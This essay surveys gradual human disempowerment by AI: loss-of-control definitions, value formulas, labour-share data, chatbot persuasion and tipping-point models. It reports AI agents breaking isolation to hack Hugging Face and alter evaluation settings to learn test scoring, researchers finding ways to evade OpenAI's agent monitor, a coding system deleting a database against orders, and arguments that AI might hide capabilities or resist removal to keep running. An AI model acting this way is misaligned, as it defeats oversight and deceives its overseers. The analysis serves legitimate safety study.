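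Even people who share a definition can disagree about how to classify a scenario. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which adopts the 2026 wording, sorts scenarios by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It puts gradual disempowerment in the extremely costly group, treating it as an accident people could still manage. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible. The definition can't resolve this, because the answer depends on what people could still switch off and whether they could live without it.

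### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues found so little agreement among existing definitions of loss of control that they proposed degrees of it instead, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting any harmful process it has already started.

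They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence in their sense is therefore narrower than irreversibility. If an AI system released a virus and doctors contained the outbreak within a month, the event would have low persistence even though the deaths were irreversible.

Stix and colleagues call the mildest of their three degrees deviation, in which an AI system causes harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. For example, a coding system recently wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. A literal reading of the European code might count this as loss of control, since the user couldn't reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues reject that reading, partly because a systemic risk under the code must have a significant impact on the EU market.

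The middle degree is bounded loss of control, which causes great damage or suffering but can eventually be contained, perhaps with heavy losses. In one cited scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. The last degree, strict loss of control, is permanent and maximally severe, and human extinction is the main example.

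Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to see where existing scenarios fall. They kept passages that explained in detail how AI could cause a bad outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. They then dropped those whose economic damage they couldn't estimate, which left 12. For half of these they found existing estimates for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half they made rough calculations.

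Eight of the 12 scenarios counted as bounded. These were two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The other four ended in human extinction and counted as strict. None of the 12 counted as a deviation.

The boundaries between the degrees are partly borrowed. The lower one is about $1.4 billion of damage, which comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. The upper one is existential catastrophe, which they place at about $550 trillion for purposes of illustration, since they found no accepted number. They convert damage D, in dollars, into a score from 0 to 100:

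score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A logarithmic scale makes sense for events that range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, but it compresses the top end. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. An event that did 1% as much damage as extinction would score 86, and one that did 50% as much would score 98. A bounded scenario can therefore appear close to extinction on their graph even if it does many times less damage.

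A more serious limitation is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes, severity and persistence. They argue that events that are harder to interrupt last longer and so cost more, which is reasonable for a blackout or a recession. But using one estimate puts every scenario on the graph's diagonal, so the graph cannot show a terrible event that ends quickly or a mild loss that lasts forever. They acknowledge that the two measures can differ in general, though they think the measures are close to equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

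Outcome A can't get a sensible score on either axis. People are richer than in the past, so by that comparison its economic damage is negative. The verbal definitions don't help much. A isn't bounded, since people can never reverse it, and it isn't clearly strict, since nobody has died and humans still control something. Outcome B counts as bounded even though it kills over 800 million people.

Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because they consider it too uncertain for their method. Their finding that most concrete scenarios are bounded is therefore no evidence that a gradual handover of power would stop part-way. That finding also comes from counting scenarios people have written, and Stix and colleagues warn that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to quantify. They do think that control could be lost without anyone being able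 to identify when, and that a scenario could cascade from one degree into the next.

### Share of long-run potential

Whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential is lost. Potential is also the hardest scale to apply, because it requires estimating how good humanity's future could have been and how much of that value survives.

Let x be the share of all the resources humanity could have used that humans still control, and assume that AI systems use the rest for things that are neither good nor bad. In outcome A, x is 0.01. If value is proportional to resources, A keeps 1% of humanity's potential. But value might instead rise quickly at first and then level off, as in

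v(x) = x / (x + 0.001).

With x at 0.01, this gives 0.01/0.011, or about 0.909. Keeping everything gives 1/1.001, or about 0.999. Dividing the first by the second shows that A keeps 91% of humanity's potential.

| Share of resources kept | Potential kept if value is proportional | Potential kept if value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% |

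This difference determines whether A is an existential catastrophe under the definition from Greaves given earlier. On the proportional view, A loses 99% of the future's value, which exceeds even the strict 90% threshold. On the other view, it loses 9%, far below the looser 50% threshold.

The 0.001 in the formula matters a great deal, because it means that humans get about half of all possible value from a thousandth of the resources. If the constant were 0.1 instead, value would still level off, but A would keep only 10% of humanity's potential. Someone who thinks that A is a minor loss therefore has to believe that extra resources stop mattering very early, not just that they matter less and less.

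Michael Huemer has defended total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On this view, twice the resources can support about twice the value. Thomas Hurka has argued that an extra person adds less value when the population is already large. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare many such views in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, and ask how close other futures come to 1.

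One of those futures is a "common-sense utopia" that never spreads beyond our solar system. In their illustration, it scores 0.8 if value has a low upper limit and almost nothing if value is proportional to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on the proportional view even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

The meaning of "1%" depends on the denominator. If humans in outcome A keep 1% of everything they could ever have reached, they have about 200 million galaxies. If they keep 1% of the Earth, their share is worth almost nothing on the proportional view, and its worth on the other view depends on how early value levels off. Wei Dai was using the larger denominator when he judged that losing only the rest of the universe would be almost as bad as losing everything.

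On the proportional view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to accept, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views with a limit don't make it easy to keep most of the value.

One problem is what the limit applies to, and the most natural choice is the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of the curve, which is almost straight because the curve is smooth. Value is then almost proportional to humanity's resources, and outcome A again keeps about 1%. To reach 91%, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. Views of that kind can rank one gamble above another even when the second gives the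 universe a better chance of going well by any standard.

The value of outcome A also depends on how bad things are counted. So far the 99% of resources that AI systems control in A has counted as zero, but the systems might use some of it in ways that cause suffering. Suppose they use a thousandth of all resources that way, and the levelling-off formula applies to bad things as well as good ones. Subtracting the bad from the good and then applying the formula leaves A with about 90% of humanity's potential. Applying the formula to each separately and then subtracting leaves only about 41%.

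MacAskill and Moorhouse find the separate method more natural and show how demanding it can be. If a good society around a single star already achieves half of all possible value, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars falls short of half when as little as one part in 10²² of it is bad. The other method has the odd result that a tiny change in the balance of good and bad can move a huge civilisation from worthless to nearly perfect. They conclude that views on which many different futures are nearly as good as the best are unlikely to be right.

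Resources may also be the wrong thing to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future could be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but one is only 0.03, so their product is about 0.02. If humanity's control over its future is such a factor, outcome A could lose nearly all its value no matter how rich people become. Someone who cares only about personal autonomy might disagree, since the people in A could still run their own lives.

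Their arguments make it more likely that A is a severe loss, which supports what Kulveit and colleagues say about relative disempowerment, but they don't prove that it is one. Someone who gave equal weight to the two functions in the table could average them and conclude that A keeps 46% of humanity's potential. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such averages depend heavily on how one puts different moral views on a common scale, and they think the fairest methods give extra weight to views without an upper limit.

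B keeps more potential than A on both functions, but only because the example guarantees that people recover. Suppose instead that they might fail and end up with nothing. Leaving the deaths aside, someone who thinks value is proportional to resources should still prefer B if the chance of recovery is above 1%. Someone who accepts the levelling-off formula should prefer B only if that chance is above 91%.

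## Whether a slow decline is noticed and corrected

People usually notice a loss because it hurts or because somebody measures it. A loss of influence over an economy or a government might not hurt, and it has no agreed unit of measurement.

### How growth can hide a loss of influence

What people can buy depends on the size of the economy as well as on their share of it. Suppose the economy grows at a rate g each year while the share that goes to people shrinks at a rate d. Their total income still rises as long as

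(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1.

As an invented example, suppose the economy grows by 8% a year while people's share of total income shrinks by 5% a year. Their income then rises by about 2.6% a year. After thirty years they have more than twice as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 60% to 13%. If growth then slowed to 3%, their income would start to fall by about 2% a year. This would be the first time their income fell, and they would already have lost most of their share.

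In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early years of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers who judged AI by their pay would feel reassured during the years when employers still needed them enough for a strike to hurt.

Government could also seem to improve. Kulveit and colleagues imagine less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law was. Citizens who wanted to criticise a decision might need another AI system to explain it.

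A cultural loss may be the hardest kind to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise that they have lost economic or political power, but that culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a cultural loss. If AI-generated stories and AI companions slowly changed what people thought worth protecting, people would experience the change as a shift in what they wanted. Boycotts and elections would then be little help, since people use them to pursue what they already want.

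One weakness of this argument is that it is hard to refute, because a believer can count anyone who seems content as further evidence of capture. To be convincing, it needs a way to tell capture from an ordinary change of values, such as the one that made individual freedom so important in the modern West.

### Repairs that hide the cause

In Christiano's story about corrupted sensors, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, repairs teach AI systems to hide problems. He put the story's assumptions about how hard alignment is and how competent society is at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of what he expected, and he didn't offer the story as a forecast.

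Repairs can hide a danger even when no system is deceiving anyone. Suppose a company's AI systems have 100 faults, and inspectors can detect 80 of them. Engineers correct those 80, and the next inspection finds nothing, so managers trust the systems with ten times as many decisions. If each fault does damage in proportion to the number of decisions, the remaining 20 now do twice as much damage as all 100 did before.

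A sequel to the 2021 comparison of takeover scenarios examines how much such repairs could achieve. If short-term fixes work on AI systems at every level of ability, people can stay safe by continuing to apply them. If the fixes never work, accidents keep happening and people may well stop deploying the systems. The most dangerous case may be in between, where fixes work on weak systems but fail on strong ones. People hand over more decisions after each success, so they depend heavily on the fixes by the time they fail.

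A chatbot's influence over a single user could grow in much the same way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only talk. The system gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm to a user who still checks the answers, but that finding might no longer hold once the user stops checking.

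### When accidents give a warning

Small accidents could alert people to a danger that the usual indicators miss. The 2021 comparison and its sequel suggest that such warning shots would be more common under these conditions:

- Companies deploy AI systems as soon as they are profitable, before the systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down.
- The systems' measures of success leave out much of what people care about, so the systems have no reason to prevent many of the accidents that people would notice.
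- People respond poorly to early failures, which then get bigger.

Warning shots would be rarer under these conditions:

- AI systems plan far ahead from the start. For example, a factory's system and an auditor's system wouldn't collude over false accounts if both expected someone to find out. They would wait until they were much more capable.
- Short-term fixes teach AI systems to behave well only while people can check on them, which postpones the trouble.

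A clumsy early response could therefore turn out better than a skilful one. Clumsiness might lead to a series of growing disasters that might persuade governments to halt development. If the underlying problem is hard enough, skilful repairs would only delay the disaster until the systems were more powerful.

People may also ignore a warning. The sequel compares AI with nuclear weapons and with fossil fuels. Governments have been careful with nuclear weapons because everyone has seen what they do, a bad decision causes damage almost at once, and a country that starts a nuclear war can expect to suffer from it. Fossil fuels brought profits long before they brought obvious damage, and much of the damage fell on people who hadn't earned the profits. A slow decline in human influence looks more like fossil fuels. In this respect slowness makes correction harder, because it lengthens the delay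 between the benefit and the harm.

Small disasters can also leave people less able to respond to the next one. AI advisers might mislead politicians and spread disinformation, or a surveillance system might fail so badly that a government has to replace it. Such failures could destroy trust and damage institutions that people would need later. A small disaster is useful as a warning only if what people learn from it outweighs the harm it does.

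Some people are more hopeful because governments often respond forcefully once a threat has done real damage, as they did with airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They would therefore worry more about a threat that did all its damage in one day than about one that grew over years. Their argument is reasonable for threats that look like attacks, but it is less reassuring about a decline that most people experience as cheaper goods and better services.

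EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* argues for an early-warning system for AI takeover. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions proposals to measure disempowerment by asking what people would do if they found it.

### How a loss in one place spreads

One answer is that healthy institutions could restrain the others. If companies stopped needing workers, voters could tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between the economy, the state and culture carry harm as easily as help. They describe a loop that could begin in the economy:

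1. AI systems do more of the work, so wages make up a smaller part of national income. Strikes lose force because employers can use AI instead, and boycotts lose force because households have less to spend.
2. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. They have less to gain from educating their citizens and less to lose by ignoring them.
3. Companies that profit from AI use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did for decades.
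4. Friendlier laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people, which takes the loop back to its start.

The loop can also begin in culture or government. People who have grown close to AI companions might campaign against the stigma of these relationships, and then against restrictions on the companies that provide the companions. Those companies would gain customers and money for lobbying. Or a government might use AI to watch its citizens and shape what they read, which would make it harder for them to organise as voters or workers.

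Even a successful correction in one area can make the problem worse in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers. The state gains leverage over them, and they lose some of the leverage they had when it needed their taxes. Regulating AI-made culture would also give the state more power over what people see. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if AI hadn't already changed what they wanted.

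*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds the loss of skill to this account. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions and become less able to challenge the ones AI systems make. For example, a welfare office that had used AI for twenty years might have nobody left who could decide a difficult case without it.

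These are all disempowerment spirals, in which a threat weakens the response to it. Organised crime can take over a city this way, by intimidating witnesses, bribing police and gaining a reputation that keeps everyone else silent. Each step makes the next one easier. A spiral can damage people's ability to understand a threat, agree on a response or carry it out. It often leaves them exposed to other dangers too, as when HIV weakens the immune system and a minor infection becomes deadly.

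People can often stop a spiral if they act early, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong this one would be. A tax on AI profits might make the state a little less responsive to citizens but still leave them much better off than without it.

Kulveit and colleagues also assume that today's institutions are fairly responsive to people, which may be too generous. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority of Americans generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If Gilens and Page are right, people would begin an AI-driven decline with less power to correct it than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

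### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the slow scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a new technology threatens them. His main examples are the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. He says that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would hold it back, and that in both, people only watch as technology develops by its own logic.

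He first argues that people act on how they interpret events, even when they are wrong. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. People can therefore start to defend their influence without measuring it accurately. They could even overreact, or react before AI had the abilities they feared.

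Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the way society behaves, caused by the expectation of superhuman AI and strong enough to redirect AI development. Predictions of a technological singularity could then turn out false because they led people to prevent it.

Jedlička expects resistance to be organised. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, writers have gone on strike for rules about AI, protesters have gone on hunger strike, and some people have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He imagines a political conflict between these groups and people whose livelihoods depend on AI.

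He also draws on psychology. People who feel their freedom is threatened often try to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. But others may become attached to AI systems and defend them. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. He expects both responses, and therefore more conflict than the slow scenarios allow for.

Jedlička's last main objection is that political systems differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, which has relied more on voluntary measures. China's Communist Party can control how companies develop and use AI, and what people hear about it. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent.

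These accounts do include some opposition. Kasirzadeh describes risk accumulating in a zigzag, with local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes, protest and revolution, but expect all of these to become less effective. They think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government, and that automated forces could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. They also say that societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" to new dangers, such as spam and social media addiction, but that AI may change culture faster than these antibodies can form.

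Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the point about political systems too. A country that limited AI might preserve its citizens' influence at home but lose influence abroad, and the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people had the least say. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the more a company gains by evading it.

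Mowshowitz also expects strikes, votes and rebellions to lose their force once the system no longer needs human workers. He doubts that requiring a human to approve important decisions would help much, because the approvers might know that they couldn't improve on the AI system's choices and that their employers would replace them if they slowed things down.

The disagreement is partly about when people would resist. Resistance has the best chance while employers, tax offices and armies still need people, so it may come too late if people wait until their incomes fall. Jedlička thinks people often act on what they expect, in which case they may resist in time. Neither account contains evidence to settle which is more likely.

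Resistance could also fail or make things worse. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He warns against trusting past escapes, because only the societies that escaped are here to discuss them (survivorship bias). He also accepts that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. A revolt might lead a government to ban AI from the courts, or instead to automate its police. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the decline would stop part-way.

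Some people are already resisting AI-generated content in everyday ways. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) studied online posts about "slop", a common insult for such content. People had cancelled subscriptions, signed petitions, reported posts in large numbers and moved to other platforms. They had noticed a change they disliked, but it was uncertain whether their tactics had any effect.

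### The falling share of income that goes to workers

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of income, among other measures. They wrote in 2025 that it had stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

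Another measure, the share of gross domestic income that goes to pay and benefits, looks even worse. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and the United States is on track for its first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

AI probably explains little of the fall in labor's share of US income so far. Barr, a Federal Reserve official quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the fall to 2001, two decades before chatbots became popular. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), says the recent productivity gains also predate AI. According to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic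 Output* (2026), economists disagree about how much of the long decline to blame on automation, on workers' weaker bargaining power or on changes in how businesses record their income.

A falling labour share can reflect a shift of economic weight from some people to others, rather than from humanity to AI, because income that doesn't go to workers goes largely to company owners, who are also people. This is why Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from both labour and capital.

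Still, the figures are a useful test of whether people correct a slow decline they can see. The government publishes them every quarter, newspapers report each new low, and the share has kept falling. One reason may be that it hasn't felt like a collapse. Hourly pay after inflation fell only 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Growth can also distract from what is happening to households. The government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. In *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that spending on AI equipment rose by 37.4%, while investment in housing fell by 3.3% and consumer spending stalled in September. The quarter shows how spending on AI can keep the headline growth rate healthy, though one quarter is not a trend and booms in business investment are nothing new.

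### What chatbots do to their users

Researchers have also begun to look for disempowerment in ordinary conversations with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues classify the ways it can happen. A chatbot can distort a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions, and the danger is greater when the user treats it as an authority, becomes attached to it or relies on it heavily. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) uses this scheme to assess a set of lessons about AI.

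The lessons deal fairly directly with the three distortions but less well with authority, attachment and reliance. Their designer focused on the mistakes people make with AI and paid less attention to how they feel about it. The designer also knew of no evidence that understanding how a chatbot works makes people less likely to treat it as a person. Teaching users to protect themselves is sensible, but this assessment only compares the lessons with a list of dangers and doesn't show that they work.

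*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a trial of 3,160 people that gives better evidence about hidden influence. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

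The small effect of covert persuasion counts against the fear that chatbots can easily change people's minds without their knowledge. It also suggests that influence that lasts for weeks isn't always stronger than brief influence. But the trial lasted two months and tested one policy, on which people already had views. The cultural drift that *Memetic Capture* describes would take much longer and affect tastes and attachments that people may never have thought about.

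The 21-point shift is a different problem, because it happened even though those people could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is fine, but the result shows that noticing an influence isn't enough to resist it.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also gained access to the company's research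 computers and changed the settings of an evaluation.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It had a date, a victim and a company to blame, which made it much easier to notice than a gradual loss of influence. The responses to it are harder to judge. A response restores human influence if it lets people see, stop or undo something that they couldn't before. Several of the responses do this, at least in part.

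In the clearest case, outsiders found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring and the company closed it. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its agents, and METR published the results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They found several ways for an agent to avoid the system. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such training run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

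OpenAI also held back a model. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October, had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Whether or not the break-in prompted it, this was a real correction, because people found a problem and stopped the release. But the decision rested with a company that earns money by releasing models. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

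Outside assessors can now see more of what the companies do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements help outsiders notice problems but don't give them the power to stop a training run or a release.

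These measures mainly target AI systems that misbehave. They would do little about systems that did their jobs well and left a growing number of people with no role in the economy or the government. Someone could therefore be encouraged by the response to the break-in and still doubt that people would correct gradual disempowerment.

Other responses have so far been little more than expressions of concern. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court could eventually force the company to change, but filing a lawsuit doesn't do so.

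The voluntary commitments are also mostly promises of future action. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If the auditors get real access, this arrangement could become a way to correct a slow decline. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is weaker. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

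## When a slow decline runs on to total loss

If corrections work only in some places, people keep part of their influence. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Carl Shulman argued that such intermediate outcomes are unstable and that humanity would probably end up at one extreme or the other.

### Why the middle might not hold

Shulman thinks that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones, and would undo most of the harm from earlier systems, such as Facebook feeds that manipulate people into clicking. But if people have already lost the power to reverse such things, he expects them to keep losing control until they have almost none over the future. The one exception he described was a world divided between human-run and AI-run states.

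A commenter called SoerenMind agreed that extremes were likely in the end, but questioned the hopeful case. A half-aligned system asked to solve alignment might aim at the wrong thing, just as it might with any other task. The most plausible way round this is for the system to propose solutions that people can check, but if people could check them, supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. In the hopeful case, every somewhat aligned system can also help to build a smarter and better-aligned successor, so people only have to get one system roughly right. SoerenMind found this plausible but called it a big assumption.

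This kind of repair pushes outcomes towards extremes. Suppose, for example, that AI systems have 100 serious faults and each generation helps to design the next. After ten generations, there are about 11 faults if each generation has 20% fewer than the one before, and about 260 if each has 10% more. The number stays near 100 only if repairs and new faults almost exactly balance.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI system whose overseers would halt it if they knew how capable it was. Such a system does better by seeming less capable, so even an aligned one might hide its abilities if it values continuing to run. The paper also argues that every system with substantial resources needs to be aligned, not just one. Systems that care about people give up resources for them, so if systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the caring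 ones become a smaller share of the total.

Christiano described the typical failure as a partial success, and suspected that he and Shulman disagreed mainly about how likely alignment was to go well. If it will probably go well, the most realistic failures are partial successes, and if it will probably go badly, they are total failures. But Christiano expected even the partial successes to break down eventually.

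Sammy Martin, who co-wrote the 2021 comparison of takeover scenarios, took a similar view to Shulman's in a discussion that year. He accepted that some outcomes are hard to classify, but thought the possibilities were probably "pretty bimodal", meaning that in most of them people either keep control of the future or lose more and more of it over time.

Part of this comes from how Martin sorted the cases. He didn't count a future as a takeover if people compete and cooperate with AI systems and can still get what they want. A future in which people got 60% of what they wanted would have to be classed as either a takeover or not, so his sorting doesn't show that few futures lie near the boundary.

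History also has many examples of people keeping harmful influence at a moderate level. Tobias Baumann, another commenter on Christiano's post, observed that companies and other organisations already seek influence and chase what is easy to measure, and that people can usually keep this in check to some degree. Martin heard a similar objection about monopolies such as Standard Oil. He replied that AI introduces nonhuman actors that seek power, which is a specific reason to expect the problem to keep growing. His reply is reasonable for AI systems that seek power, but it doesn't cover a decline in which obedient systems replace people because they are cheaper.

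Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. People could lose the power to reverse a decline and still keep a good deal if AI systems never became strong enough to take it.

### Points of no return

In Shulman's argument, everything depends on when people lose the power to reverse things. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued in 2020 that this is the date to forecast. He called it the point of no return and defined it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gave three examples in which it comes before any AI system holds political power:

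- A superhuman AI system is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers will soon release their own. The conquest might take years, but people have no way to prevent it.
- Weak, specialised AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their progress or keep them out of positions of power.
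- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously, even though AI isn't yet good at much else.

Someone living through the economic example would see rising profits and useful products. The damage would still lie ahead, but the people who might have prevented it would already have lost the political argument.

Kokotajlo defined the point of no return relative to a particular group of people and the influence they have now. A small charity might therefore lose its last chance to change anything years before a large government did. He also said that influence might fade over several years, with no single date standing out, and that this might already have begun.

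The disempowerment spirals described earlier follow the same pattern. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) place the critical threshold at a point where the victims still have considerable power, but less than they now need. A country at war may lose so many factories that it cannot keep making weapons, long before the enemy reaches its capital. A company may lose so many key employees that nobody can restore its culture, even though it continues to trade.

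A spiral can also have several thresholds, and passing one doesn't mean passing the next. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a pandemic, in which people might first lose the chance to contain the disease, then suffer a permanent economic setback, then lose key institutions, and finally die out. They say that a spiral can get completely out of hand without destroying its victim, though the victim ends up permanently weaker. So people who pass a point of no return can't get back to where they started, but they may still be able to avoid losing everything. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks work this way.

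### A toy model with a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small extra push causes a large change. Researchers who study critical transitions look for such points in climates, ecosystems and financial markets. Kasirzadeh applies the idea to AI and compares it to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, but leaves out the mathematics as too technical for her paper. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

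A toy model can at least make Shulman's argument exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't forecast anything. Let h be humans' share of influence, from 0 to 1. Let p be the pressure that erodes it and c the strength of correction. The share changes each year by

dh/dt = h[c·h(1 − h) − p].

Multiplying this out gives a loss of p·h and a gain of c·h²(1 − h). Pressure removes a fixed fraction of people's remaining influence. In the gain, (1 − h) is the influence they have lost and could win back, and h² makes correction weaken quickly as their influence shrinks. One reason to expect this is that people need influence both to find out what is going wrong and to do something about it. If both abilities halve, the h² factor falls to a quarter.

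If c is 1 per year, correction and pressure balance when h(1 − h) = p. With p at 0.16, this happens at h = 0.8, which is a stable level, and at h = 0.2, which is a threshold. If a crisis cut people's share from 0.8 to 0.3, it would climb back to 0.8. If the crisis cut their share to 0.15, correction would be too weak to offset the pressure, and h would fall towards zero.

This model matches Shulman's argument fairly well, except that people in it can live with a partial loss indefinitely, as they do at 0.8. But zero is the only stable level below 0.5, so a permanent partial loss cannot exceed half.

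h(1 − h) is at most 0.25, when h is 0.5. If p rises above 0.25, correction can't match it at any level, and only zero remains. The tipping point is where the stable level disappears. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) similarly describes loss of control as the disappearance of a fixed point, a level where a system can come to rest.

The speed of the decline depends on how far the pressure exceeds 0.25:

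| Fall in humans' share | Years at p = 0.26 | Years at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 31.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| Whole fall | 53.4 | 4.9 |

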